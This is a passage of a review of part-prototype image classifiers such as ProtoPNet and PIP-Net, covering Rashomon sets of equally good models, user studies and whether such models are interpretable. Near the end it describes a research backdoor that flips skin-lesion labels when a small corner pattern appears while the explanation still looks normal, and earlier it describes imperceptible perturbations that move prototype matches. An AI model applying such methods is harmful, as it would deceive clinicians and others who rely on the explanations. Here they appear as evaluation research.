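They first train one ProtoPNet and fix its backbone and prototypes. This fixes the prototype activations for each photograph, so only the weights in the classification head can vary. They also set the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own to zero, so a model with 2,000 prototypes for 200 species has 2,000 weights instead of 400,000.

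Next, they fit these weights. This is a form of logistic regression, and its loss is shaped like a bowl with no separate valleys, so ordinary training can find the best weights, w*. Close to the bottom of the bowl, the loss is approximately quadratic:

loss(w) ≈ loss(w*) + ½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*)

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how steeply the loss curves as each pair of weights changes. There is no first-order term because the slope at the bottom is zero. A head belongs to the Rashomon set if this approximate loss is at most θ, which means

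½ (w − w*)ᵀ H (w − w*) ≤ θ − loss(w*)

The weights that satisfy this condition fill an ellipsoid, a stretched ball centred on w*. In most of the experiments, θ is 1.1 times the lowest loss.

Redundant prototypes stretch the ellipsoid. Suppose the wing and head prototypes are nearly interchangeable, so that H has 1s on its diagonal and 0.98 elsewhere. The ellipsoid is then about ten times as long in the direction that trades wing weight for head weight as in the direction that raises both. The data therefore determine the sum of the two weights much more precisely than their difference.

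To sample a head, the software moves from w* in a random direction towards the ellipsoid's surface. A user who objects to a prototype can remove it, which restricts the set to the slice of the ellipsoid where that prototype's weight is zero. This slice is also an ellipsoid, so the user can keep removing prototypes. If the slice is empty, every head within the limit gives the prototype a nonzero weight, and the software displays a warning. Users can also require a minimum weight for a prototype. The resulting set isn't an ellipsoid, so the software applies these requirements last.

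Removing a prototype shifts the other weights. With two prototypes and an off-diagonal entry of ρ, the best remaining head adds ρ times the removed weight to the other prototype's weight. If both weights were 5 and ρ is 0.9, the remaining weight rises to 9.5.

Donnelly and colleagues found shifts of this size in trained models. When they removed prototype 414 from one model, the weight of prototype 415 roughly doubled, although they describe 415 as "a fairly different prototype". In a second example, in which a model classifies a photograph of a least auklet, a small seabird, removing prototype 13 raised the weight of prototype 12 from 5.014 to 9.029. In an explanation of that photograph, prototype 12 would now contribute nearly twice as many points, though the photograph and the activation are unchanged.

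### Removing prototypes in practice

Donnelly and colleagues tested Proto-RSet on photographs of birds, cars and dogs, using six backbones for each subject. In all 18 cases, computing the set took less than 20 minutes once the first model was trained. They then removed up to 100 random prototypes from each model, one at a time. Each removal took at most a few seconds, and test accuracy stayed level or rose slightly.

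The claimed guarantee of good performance covers only the approximate loss on the training photographs. Moving a weight from 5 to 0 takes the head far from w*, where the quadratic approximation may be less accurate. The test results therefore support the method better than the guarantee does.

Simpler methods can also preserve accuracy. One baseline deletes the prototypes and refits all the remaining weights. Another sets the prototypes' weights to zero and retrains the head with a penalty against using them again. According to the paper's main text, only the first baseline kept its accuracy, but the caption of the accuracy chart names the second instead. If either did, the stable accuracy is mostly due to redundant prototypes, and Proto-RSet contributes speed and the warning.

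Removing a hundred prototypes at random is also a mild test of redundancy, because the models began with 8 to 16 prototypes per class and the bird models lost an average of only half a prototype per species. Wang and colleagues' result with MGProto is more striking, since keeping only one prototype in ten lowered accuracy by one percentage point.

In a user study, Donnelly and colleagues deliberately introduced a bias into a model and asked people to remove it. They put a coloured square on every training photograph of 100 bird species, with a different colour for each species, and left the other 100 species and all the validation and test photographs unaltered. They judged that 27 of the resulting model's 1,509 prototypes clearly matched the squares. They recruited people through an online platform to find and remove such prototypes, and 51 completed the task. The analysis covers 31 of them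 and excludes anyone who found fewer than three of the 27 or removed more than two prototypes that came from photographs without a square.

These users removed 80.8 prototypes on average and took 33.6 minutes in all. The table compares how much computing time each method needed to remove the prototypes the users chose, and how much validation accuracy changed as a result. ProtoPDebug is an earlier tool that retrains the network.

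| Method | Computing time (minutes) | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RSet | 2.1 | −0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Weights set to zero, head retrained | 8.4 | −0.6 ± 0.6 |
| Weights set to zero, nothing else changed | 0.0 | −6.4 ± 2.9 |
| ProtoPDebug | 93.7 | +0.8 ± 10.4 |

The third row shows that some of the removed prototypes had been useful on photographs without squares. When the remaining weights could adjust, they made up for nearly all of the loss.

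These accuracy figures don't measure whether the bias is gone, because the validation photographs have no squares. The backbone learned from the squares and hasn't changed, so other prototypes may still respond to them. Donnelly and colleagues examined the model produced by one user who had found all 27, and it still contained seven prototypes that mostly covered squares. A stronger test would put the wrong species' square on each test photograph and count how many predicted labels change.

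The second case involved photographs of skin lesions in seven categories, some benign and some malignant. The trained model had 21 distinct prototypes. Donnelly and colleagues judged that ten either missed the lesion or duplicated another prototype. When they removed nine of these, accuracy rose from 70.4 to 71.0 per cent. The software warned that every head within the limit used the tenth. When they removed it as well, accuracy fell to 57.9 per cent.

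The warning applied only to the prototypes the model had at the time. Donnelly and colleagues later added 25 random patches from the training photographs as prototypes. They could then remove all ten original targets, plus nine of the new patches that showed background, and accuracy was the same as at the start.

It is also unclear whether the tenth prototype should have been removed. Users of Proto-RSet judge prototypes by their pictures, and heat maps can highlight the background when the model matched the object. The prototype seemed to miss the lesion but was very important to the model, so its picture may have marked the wrong place, or the surrounding skin may help with diagnosis. If the picture was wrong, removing the prototype made the explanation look better without improving the model's reasons.

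### A better model or an arbitrary reason

Donnelly and colleagues treat having many good models as an opportunity. Two of them, Jon Donnelly and Cynthia Rudin, also worked on an earlier position paper, *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), which argues that users are rarely satisfied with their first interpretable model because they can see its flaws. Correcting the flaws by retraining is slow, a problem the paper calls the "interaction bottleneck". If the software has already computed many good models, an expert can pick one that fits what they know.

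The same paper gives an example of similarly accurate models that rely on different variables. Rudin and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict whether people would repay a loan, then scrambled one variable at a time to see how much each model's loss rose. Scrambling an external risk score raised the loss of boosted trees by 18 per cent, but that of logistic regression by only 2 per cent. For the share of available credit in use, the figures were 3 and 23 per cent. An interpretable additive model didn't use that share at all and relied most on the number of recent credit enquiries. All three models were right about 72 to 74 per cent of the time.

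If several reasons fit the data equally well, the one a user sees may depend on an arbitrary choice in training. In *Revisiting Rashomon*, D'Amour (2021) compares the Rashomon effect to what statisticians call a lack of identification, where the available data can't settle a question. Breiman suggested averaging the good models, but D'Amour doubts that averaging contradictory accounts produces the right one. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018), Fisher, Rudin and Dominici note that there may also be many equally good averages.

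The two readings agree on the facts, and which one fits a given case depends on whether anyone has a reason to prefer one model to another. Users had a reason to prefer a model without the coloured squares, because a square tells you nothing about a bird. There was no such reason in the case of prototypes 12 and 13. Donnelly and colleagues removed prototype 13 arbitrarily to show what would happen, and an ornithologist might be happy with either model. If the choice between models is arbitrary, being able to choose doesn't make the reasons the chosen model gives any less arbitrary.

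An explanation can be true of a model even if the data didn't require that model. The explanations of the least auklet before and after the removal can both be faithful, since each lists the contributions that its own model's head adds up. They don't contradict each other, because they describe different models. But neither shows that the data required its model's particular weights. The claim that part-prototype classifiers are interpretable by design is only about whether their explanations are true of the model.

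An engineer checking a deployed model mainly needs the first answer. A dermatologist who hopes to learn what distinguishes two kinds of lesion needs the second, because another model might point to something else. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) makes the same point about people who model how data arise, because they can't tell which of many equally good models generated the data. Someone refused a loan may also care about the second answer, particularly if another model would have approved the loan. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) cites earlier work that calls this a "crisis of justifiability".

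Proto-RSet's ellipsoid could help to answer the second question for the head. The weight of prototype j can be anywhere in the range

w*ⱼ ± √( 2 (θ − loss(w*)) × (H⁻¹)ⱼⱼ )

where the last factor, taken from the inverse of H, is large if other prototypes can stand in for j. If the range includes zero, the model can do without the prototype. Software could print this range next to each contribution. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici proposed a similar range for how much a whole class of good models relies on a variable. The ranges need care, however, because zero could be possible for the wing and for the head while the model still needs one of them.

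Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, recommend comparing good models built for the same purpose to find out whether the data have one description or several. They consider it a fallacy to assume that there is always one true explanation. Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, made such a comparison with models that predict a car's next action. They trained 100 boosted-tree models, which they class as interpretable, and 116 graph neural networks, and kept the 32 networks that were accurate enough. The explanations disagreed substantially within both groups, and they suggest that this ambiguity is inherent in the problem.

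Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) found in *Can we Agree?* that explanations from different kinds of model varied widely with fewer than 128 training examples and gradually converged as the training data grew. Their data were tables, such as medical and credit records, so the 128 figure doesn't carry over to photographs. But the standard bird collection has only about 59 photographs per species, including those kept for testing, so more photographs might rule out some of the alternatives.

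### What a fixed backbone leaves out

All the heads in a Proto-RSet use the same features and prototypes. Retraining from scratch can change both, and Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't cover the entire Rashomon set. A Proto-RSet therefore understates how many different reasons equally accurate models could give. In one small example, two ProtoPNets that Soria and colleagues trained for separate studies were about equally accurate on birds, but one needed longer lists of prototypes than the other to guarantee its labels.

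D'Amour and 39 colleagues studied retraining on a larger scale, in image classifiers, medical systems and language models. Most of the versions they compared differed only in their random starting weights, and performed almost equally well on ordinary test data. On harder tests, such as images that were pixelated or came from a different type of camera, the differences between versions were sometimes ten times as large. The starting weights had affected what the models relied on, but this didn't show in their accuracy on ordinary test data.

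Equally accurate models can also give the same image different labels. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained groups of 100 image networks that differed only in random aspects of training. They kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, at most three percentage points, and counted the test images on which at least two of them disagreed. On CIFAR-10, where the networks were about 86 per cent accurate, this happened for up to about half of the images. On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures where accuracy was about 93 per cent, it usually happened for less than 20 per cent.

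An image counts towards these figures if even one network in a large group labels it differently, so they overstate how often two particular networks disagree. Two networks that are each wrong on 14 per cent of images can disagree on at most 28 per cent, since at least one must be wrong whenever they differ. Still, for many CIFAR-10 images, the label depended on which network a developer kept.

Apicella and colleagues also found that when two networks gave the same label, post-hoc methods could highlight different pixels for each. They caution that this isn't conclusive evidence of different internal mechanisms. The number of good models didn't reliably predict how much they disagreed. On tabular data, changing the starting weights often left fewer networks within the margin, but those networks disagreed more. The size of an ellipsoid of heads therefore doesn't reliably indicate how much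 their labels vary.

When several good models are available, Apicella and colleagues recommend reporting how often each feature is among the most important. This is straightforward for pixels, because every network receives the same ones. It would also work within a Proto-RSet, where prototype 414 is the same vector in every head. Retraining a ProtoPNet produces different prototypes, so a developer would first have to match the prototypes in the two models, perhaps by comparing the photographs that activate them.

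## Birds matched to cars: what the model and people count as similar

An explanation of the form "this looks like that" helps a reader only if patches that are close together in latent space also look alike to people. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues, 2021) argued that patches ProtoPNet scores as similar must look similar to a person, and that patches that look similar to a person must get similar scores. Pointing at two matching parts explains something only if the reader finds them alike for the same reasons the model matched them. Otherwise, the reader would have to interpret the latent vectors, which come from an ordinary deep network and are as hard to read as those in any other classifier.

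### A head matched to a stomach

To test the first direction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets with three different backbones on bird photographs. They started with a photograph that the model labelled correctly and matched to a prototype in a sensible place, such as one bird's head matched to another head of the same species. An optimiser then altered the photograph to move the best match elsewhere, such as to the stomach. It could change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, too little for a person to notice. In one example, the head prototype matched the stomach more strongly than it had matched the head. The model's labels stayed correct throughout.

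The two photographs look the same to a person and have the same label, but one explanation points to the head and the other to the stomach.

Hoffmann and colleagues also measured how often such changes work by trying to move each of the five most active prototypes in 200 photographs. At least one of the five moved in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with a ResNet18 backbone and in 93 per cent with ResNet34. Changes of the same size could also reduce the accuracy of both models to zero, so the weakness lies as much in deep networks as in prototypes. Such changes do not occur by accident. Training on deliberately altered photographs cut the success rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about 20 percentage points.

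### A clue that nobody can see

The second experiment is more worrying because it needs no optimiser. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, and it leaves faint traces. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 bird species at random and heavily compressed all their training photographs, so the traces indicated whether a bird belonged to one of those 100 species. Something similar could happen if a hospital combined scans from two sources.

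For test photographs of the compressed species, they found the most active prototype and then gave the model the same photographs uncompressed. In their examples, the prototype's activation dropped sharply. The other activations did not all shrink in proportion, so different prototypes became the most active. The table shows the effect on accuracy, in per cent.

| Backbone | Ordinary training | Trained with the clue, clue present in test | Trained with the clue, clue absent in test |
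|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 75.8 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet34 | 79.6 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG19 | 76.4 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The clue raised accuracy by 3 to 5 points, and removing it lowered accuracy by more than 30. If accuracy on the other 100 species stayed close to the models' average with the clue, accuracy on the species that lost it must have been only 9 to 18 per cent.

So compression strongly affected the label, but the explanation still showed one bird's head next to another's. A better heat map wouldn't have helped, because compression leaves traces across the whole photograph.

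Hoffmann and colleagues got much steadier activations by compressing a random half of the photographs during training, regardless of species. This taught the model to ignore a difference that people ignore. Nauta and colleagues built the same idea into PIP-Net, which processes two altered copies of each training photograph. For each patch, training adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the dot product of the two copies' prototype scores. If both copies score 0.9 on one prototype and 0.1 on another, the dot product is 0.82 and the penalty is 0.20. If one copy's scores are swapped, the dot product is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. The method only works for alterations that the developer includes, and a developer who doesn't know that half the collection was compressed has no reason to include compression.

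### Naming birds with pictures of cars

ProtoPNet's projection step gives each prototype the vector of a real training patch, which is supposed to tie the prototype to something recognisable. In *Birds look like cars*, Hubert Baniecki and Przemyslaw Biecek showed that projection does little to guarantee this. They trained ProtoViT models to label the 200 bird species, replaced the prototypes with the most similar patches from photographs of cars, and briefly retrained the models. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 bird species that are not among the 200. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs, in per cent.

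| Backbone | Prototypes from the training birds | From unfamiliar birds | From cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5 | 79.7 | 77.8 |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1 | 84.2 | 83.6 |
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 85.7 |

With the CaiT backbone, switching to car prototypes lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, and they worked as well as prototypes from unfamiliar birds. That accuracy is almost identical to the 85.8 per cent that Ma and colleagues originally reported for ProtoViT with this backbone. With DeiT-Tiny, the smallest backbone, accuracy fell by 6.7 points.

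In one photograph of a least auklet, the most important match was between the bird's eye and a car's headlight, with a similarity of 3.23 out of a possible 4. That score is the sum of four cosines between tiles of the eye and tiles of the headlight, and their average corresponds to an angle of about 36 degrees. Another prototype matched birds' bellies to a headlight, and a third matched black wings to black car doors. Many matches seem to be based on colour. For two photographs of lazuli buntings, which are partly blue, the top match was a blue part of a car.

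Baniecki and Biecek warn against trusting even these descriptions, because readers may supply the reason for a match themselves. A reader who sees an eye next to a headlight will notice that both are round and shiny, and may conclude that the model matched them for that reason. People do the same with ordinary bird prototypes, where the guess is harder to doubt. Baniecki and Biecek also showed that someone can change a model's decision while its explanation still looks normal.

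### What the car prototypes prove

The headlight explanation is faithful in that the headlight's vector is the prototype and the 3.23 enters the score, but people learn little about auklets from it.

The experiment shows that a model can be highly accurate without having meaningful prototypes. Baniecki and Biecek altered the models on purpose, so the result doesn't prove that ordinary training produces meaningless prototypes. Normal projection takes patches only from training photographs of the prototype's own class, which rules out cars. When they used car photographs for the projection step during training, without searching for close matches, accuracy was 9 to 16 points below normal.

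A milder reading of the result is that the new prototypes work roughly as the old ones did, but with misleading pictures, because the search chose car patches whose vectors were already close to the bird prototypes. Alternatively, the prototypes may hardly matter, because two thousand activations could carry enough information for the classification head to classify a bird whatever the prototypes are. If a model with random vectors as prototypes were nearly as accurate after retraining, the second reading would be right.

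Prototypes that people would call irrelevant also turn up in models that nobody has tampered with. Lin and Wright trained an ordinary ProtoPNet to detect manipulated faces, and it was right 93.2 per cent of the time. Of the ten prototypes they show, two highlight cheeks and eight highlight the background, though some of the eight may be heat-map errors. Their own model, whose prototypes cover six regions of the face, was about equally accurate, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference.

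In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) got a similar result with computer-generated pictures of cubes, cones and other shapes. Each class had its own combination of three shapes. All the prototypes for one class highlighted the background, yet test accuracy was still high. In a simpler version, each class had two shapes that appeared in no other class, but ProtoPNet learned two nearly identical prototypes per class. One shape was enough to identify the class, so training didn't require the model to represent the other.

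Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili explain in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) that a classifier generally doesn't need close matches, because it only has to separate the classes. If a patch is at distance 5 from a fox prototype and at distance 6 from every other prototype, the model can correctly answer "fox" even though the patch is not close to any prototype. They trained TesNet to distinguish seven groups of cats and dogs with one prototype per group. It was right about 88 per cent of the time, even though the matching patches looked very little like the prototypes.

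### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Most users will see a bird matched to another plausible bird rather than to a headlight, so it matters whether they can tell when the match is bad. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 950 people recruited online, 50 for each of 19 studies. For comparison, it included GradCAM's post-hoc heat maps and BagNet, a model that adds up evidence from small regions of the image.

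In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and said whether they thought the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with an explanation, and had to pick the correct one. Kim and colleagues hid the species names so that people had to rely on the explanations. The figures are percentages for bird photographs.

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct one picked out of four |
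|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 73.2 | 53.6 | 54.5 |
| ProtoTree | 66.0 | 62.8 | 33.8 |
| BagNet | 75.6 | 57.6 | 45.6 |
| GradCAM | 72.4 | 67.2 | 71.2 |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias because people who see an explanation tend to assume the prediction is right. ProtoPNet does slightly best in this task, with a gap of about 20 points between correct and wrong predictions, compared with only 3 points for ProtoTree.

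The last column covers photographs that the model labelled correctly. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. ProtoPNet's explanations clearly carried some information, but the post-hoc heat maps did better. This counts somewhat against the view that explanations built into a model are more useful than those added afterwards, although usefulness and faithfulness are different things.

Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the model's scores was near zero (0.06). For ProtoPNet, the rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, and neither was statistically significant. The reported p-values are consistent with only ten data points, so even a moderate relationship could easily have failed to reach significance.

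People still liked the explanations. They would switch to a model without explanations only if it were 6 to 11 points more accurate, with the larger margins for riskier uses. They rated their understanding of the method slightly lower after seeing their scores.

### Clear pictures, poor matches

Davoodi and colleagues argue that people use HIVE's rating scales inconsistently, that its rectangles around matched parts often cover more than the model matched, and that hiding the activations leaves out information the model uses. In their study, they outlined only the region where a prototype's map was above 70 per cent. Online workers who had passed a qualifying test chose between two examples, or answered "both" or "none". The study tested six model designs on photographs of birds, cars and animals. Two of these are variants of ProtoPNet: Deformable ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can change shape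 to fit an image, and SPARROW, which has extra training terms to keep prototypes distinct.

The table shows, in percentages, how often workers accepted a prototype as a clear, relevant part, how often they found the prototype and its match similar, and how often they could guess the model's decision from its explanation.

| Design | Clear prototype | Similar match | Decision guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
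| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |

The most important figures are in the middle column, where workers accepted fewer than half of each design's matches as similar, even though these matches were for the prototypes that counted most in each decision. Workers also accepted 30.6 per cent of the pairs from ACE, only ten points below ProtoPNet, although ACE just groups image regions by similarity and doesn't classify anything. Misplaced heat maps could account for some of the poor matches, because workers judged the outlined regions.

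TesNet and ProtoTree show that a clear prototype doesn't guarantee a good match. A user can recognise a beak immediately but not see why the model rates a certain patch as similar to it.

Workers could guess the model's choice without looking at the pictures, so the high figures in the last column are less impressive than they look. Workers saw the ten most active prototypes in order, each with a relative confidence and its class number. If seven of the ten belong to class 17, the model probably chose class 17. ProtoPool's prototypes can belong to several classes, so each came with three class numbers, and workers guessed correctly only half the time.

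Davoodi and colleagues also left out any photograph whose label would have changed if the model had used only those ten prototypes. This rule would exclude 88 per cent of ProtoPool's decisions on birds. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, the label stayed the same only 39 per cent of the time. A list of ten prototypes is therefore a poor guide to most of ProtoPool's decisions.

Sinhamahapatra and colleagues found a similar contrast with 15 users and ten everyday classes. Users could name the class from its ProtoPNet prototypes 98 per cent of the time, but they unanimously found a prototype useful in only 27 per cent of cases. A person can recognise a snowmobile from ten pictures of its parts without knowing what the model compares.

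A more demanding test is whether people can predict where a prototype will match. In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) showed 120 people a prototype and asked which of four regions in a new photograph it corresponded to. They were right 60 per cent of the time for PIP-Net and 69 per cent for DisParQ, which learns its prototypes without class labels and assigns each patch to exactly one of them. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. Assuming people guessed at random when they didn't know the answer, they knew it 47 per cent of the time for PIP-Net and 59 per cent for DisParQ. This is much better than HIVE's correlations would suggest, though the tasks and models differ. People still couldn't predict the match in about half of cases.

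### Prototypes that mix several parts

Sometimes a match makes no sense because the prototype doesn't represent a single feature. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues show a PIP-Net prototype that matches heads in some photographs and wings in others. If an explanation illustrates this prototype with a head but matches it to a wing in the new photograph, the user sees "this wing looks like that head".

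Nauta and colleagues introduced a measure called purity to detect such mixtures. The bird collection marks the positions of 15 body parts in each photograph. To calculate a prototype's purity, one takes the ten patches that activate it most and finds the share that contain the most common part. If nine of the ten patches contain a beak, the purity is 0.9. Michalski and colleagues give these figures for birds:

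| Design and backbone | Accuracy (%) | Average purity |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPool, ResNet50 | 85.5 | 0.35 |
| PIP-Net, ConvNeXt-tiny | 84.3 | 0.92 |
| ProtoTree, ResNet50 | 82.2 | 0.13 |
| PIP-Net, ResNet50 | 82.0 | 0.63 |
| ProtoPNet, ResNet50 | 79.2 | 0.44 |

More accurate models don't always have higher purity. The most accurate model in the table has the second-lowest purity, and nobody altered any of these models to produce that result.

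ProtoTree's score of 0.13 is surprisingly low, given that Davoodi and colleagues' workers found nine in ten of its prototypes clear. But the workers saw only one training patch for each prototype. Someone shown a clear picture of a beak can't tell that the same prototype also matches feet and tails. Misplaced patches may also explain part of the low score, since ProtoTree's maps are often inaccurate.

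Purity also has limitations. It counts body parts and ignores colour, so a prototype that matches both red and black throats can score 1. It covers only the ten strongest matches, so it can miss a prototype that matches beaks in those ten but something else in weaker matches that still affect decisions. The score also depends on the backbone. Pardyl and colleagues measured a purity of only 0.47 for a PIP-Net built on DINOv2, and 0.55 for DisParQ.

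A prototype can consistently match one concept and still be irrelevant to the bird. In the user study in *Tell me why* (2025), people judged whether the patches for a prototype showed a single concept. In a bird classifier, every patch for one prototype showed a bird's breast, while 82 per cent of the patches for another showed a human. A third prototype matched text in the photographs, such as signatures, which might help predict the label but isn't part of the bird.

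### Splitting a prototype in two

Michalski and colleagues' method, YoursProtoP, lets users repair mixed prototypes in PIP-Net. To find likely mixtures, the software takes the patches with the highest activations for each prototype and links any two whose vectors are similar. It then looks for groups in which every patch is linked to every other. A prototype with at least two such groups may be a mixture, and the software lists the prototypes with the most dissimilar groups first.

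A user looks at the patches and marks each as concept A, concept B or something else. The software copies the prototype, along with its weights in the classification head. A patch that matched the original perfectly now scores 0.5 on each copy, so its total contribution stays the same for the moment. Training then adjusts only the two copies and leaves the rest of the network alone. The loss for a patch is

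- −log(score of the first copy), if the patch shows concept A
- −log(score of the second copy), if it shows concept B
- a penalty on both copies, if the patch belongs to another prototype and either copy scores above about 0.095

PIP-Net's scores at each position add up to 1, so raising one copy's score tends to lower the other's, and the two copies diverge without needing a loss term to separate them. Finally, the software gives the two copies new weights in the classification head and trains those weights for one pass through the data.

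Michalski and colleagues split the ten most mixed bird prototypes using the groups that the software had found. Their average purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90, while the model's accuracy stayed at 84.3 per cent. The overall gain is small, since PIP-Net uses about 500 prototypes for birds and their average purity was already 0.92. On a collection of artificial birds, accuracy declined as the number of splits grew, so a developer might not be able to split every mixed prototype without losing accuracy.

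They also ran a study with 54 people, 18 for each of three collections. Each person looked at ten prototypes that the software had flagged, split those that seemed mixed and judged the result. The task took six to ten minutes on average.

| Images | Judged mixed before the split (%) | Judged more consistent after it (%) | Agreement between users on the patches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 91.7 | 88.3 | 89 |
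| Cars | 86.1 | 84.2 | 87 |
| Pets | 70.6 | 80.4 | 50 |

Participants knew they had just helped split these prototypes, which may have inclined them to see an improvement. Asking them to also judge a random split would show how much of the effect comes from that.

The low agreement on pets may mean that those prototypes mix more than two concepts, which the method can handle only by splitting them repeatedly. The low agreement also means that two users could split the same prototype differently and get different explanations of the same label.

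## Whether these models deserve to be called interpretable

Researchers broadly agree on how part-prototype classifiers calculate a label, but not on whether this makes the models interpretable. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "interpretable" means.

### Flaws that users can see and correct

Cynthia Rudin, one of ProtoPNet's inventors, has long argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. In their paper on Proto-RSet, Donnelly and colleagues, who include Rudin, say interpretability matters because it allows users to verify a model's reasoning. A ProtoPNet user can check the prototypes for anything the model shouldn't have learned, and the matches for pairs with no meaningful connection.

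On this view, a prototype that shows a coloured square counts in the design's favour, because the user has found a fault and knows which part of the calculation to change. Donnelly and colleagues think users can find such faults easily.

This works only for faults that show up in the pictures. The compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment changed many labels, but no picture of a prototype would have revealed them. Even visible faults are difficult to remove automatically. Chen and colleagues proposed a rule for deleting prototypes that match the background. In a test on bird images reported in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, the rule deleted about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, but the rest covered about as much background as before.

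### A readable head on an unreadable backbone

Saralajew and colleagues consider it "misleading" to call a deep part-prototype classifier interpretable. They would accept "partially interpretable" if the head is well designed, since a user can then follow the last step of the calculation. But a deep network computes the similarities, and nobody can say why it places two patches close together. They say this limit also applies to their own bird classifier.

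They do call their small digit classifier interpretable, because it has no backbone and compares each image directly with pictures. That standard is hard to meet for photographs. By their count, storing one full-size prototype for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes takes 150 million numbers, compared with 26 million for an entire ResNet50. Even a simple distance formula doesn't guarantee a similarity that people would recognise. Moving a handwritten digit a few pixels sideways can greatly change its pixel-by-pixel distance from a prototype, though a person still sees the same digit.

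Wolf and colleagues are more optimistic. They hold that without the logarithm, ProtoPNet's decision is faithful to the distances, and they would change only the heat maps, redrawing them with Shapley values. They also distinguish explaining what contributed to a prediction, which a comparison with examples can do, from explaining how the network transformed the image to reach that prediction. A Shapley map helps explain the transformation by showing which pixels affected a distance, but it doesn't show why the network treats those pixels as a match, so Saralajew and colleagues' objection would still apply.

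### Models that only look interpretable

In *Birds look like cars*, Baniecki and Biecek conclude that the design only looks interpretable, because readers supply their own reasons for the matches. They also find it unclear whether a reader should focus more on a prototype's similarity or its weight.

They then tested whether someone could hide a deliberate change to a model. They retrained PIP-Nets that classify skin lesions as benign or malignant, so that the label would switch whenever a small pattern appeared in a corner of the photograph. An extra training term kept the patch vectors close to those of the unaltered photograph, so the explanation would look the same. With the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone, accuracy on ordinary photographs stayed at about 87.5 per cent, and adding the pattern switched the label 91 per cent of the time.

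PIP-Net's head uses only activations and fixed weights, so if the label changes, at least one activation must have changed too. A user who compared the full tables for the two photographs would find the difference, but the tables wouldn't show that the corner caused it. The attack is strong evidence against relying on a few pictures, but it doesn't show that the arithmetic is hidden.

### Explanations with a guarantee

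Soria and colleagues still write of these models' "inherent interpretability", but say that their results qualify earlier claims about it. They want each explanation to guarantee the label, which makes it more reliable but can also make it much harder to read. They acknowledge that explanations with thousands of items are probably too long for people to use, and that prototypes have no direct link to human concepts.

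### Different questions behind one word

Much of this disagreement arises because the researchers ask different questions. Wolf and colleagues, like Saralajew and colleagues, ask whether a person can follow the arithmetic, and think a suitable head makes this possible. Baniecki and Biecek ask whether the parts mean anything to people. Soria and colleagues ask whether the explanation predicts how the model would label other images. Donnelly and colleagues' case for correcting faults depends on both arithmetic that people can see and parts that mean something to them.

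A model can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. The bird classifier with car prototypes has visible arithmetic, and its full table of activations determines the label, but people learn little about an auklet from a headlight prototype. In the penguin example, the parts are easy to understand and the arithmetic is visible, but the top-1 list fits both species.

"Partially interpretable" fits this evidence best, but the term doesn't specify whether a user gets the full table or the short list, which have very different properties.

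### Twelve properties of an explanation

*The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (Nauta and Seifert, 2023) applies twelve properties of a good explanation to these models. They are called Co-12 because the names of all twelve begin with "Co". The last column of the table matches each property with a conflict that a suitable test of it could expose.

| Property | What it concerns | Conflict it could expose |
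|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the explanation matches the model's computation | Heat maps that mark different pixels |
| Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers | One short list that fits two labels |
| Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations, including from retrained models | Equally accurate models with different reasons |
| Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations | A match that jumps from head to stomach |
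| Contrastivity | Whether different decisions get different explanations | One short list that fits two labels |
| Covariate complexity | How easily people understand the features | A prototype that matches both heads and wings |
| Compactness | The size of the explanation | None |
| Composition | Its format and organisation | Rankings by activation and by contribution |
| Confidence | Whether it includes accurate probabilities | Near-certain labels that are often wrong |
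| Context | Whether it suits the user's needs | None directly |
| Coherence | Whether it fits prior knowledge | Birds matched to cars |
| Controllability | Whether the user can interact with it | None directly |

Nauta and Seifert say that part-prototype classifiers satisfy several of these properties by design. They argue that the explanation is the model itself, so it must be correct and fully account for the output. In their view, only the pictures of the prototypes need to be tested for correctness. They also argue that contrastivity is built in, since a different label requires different reasoning and therefore a different explanation.

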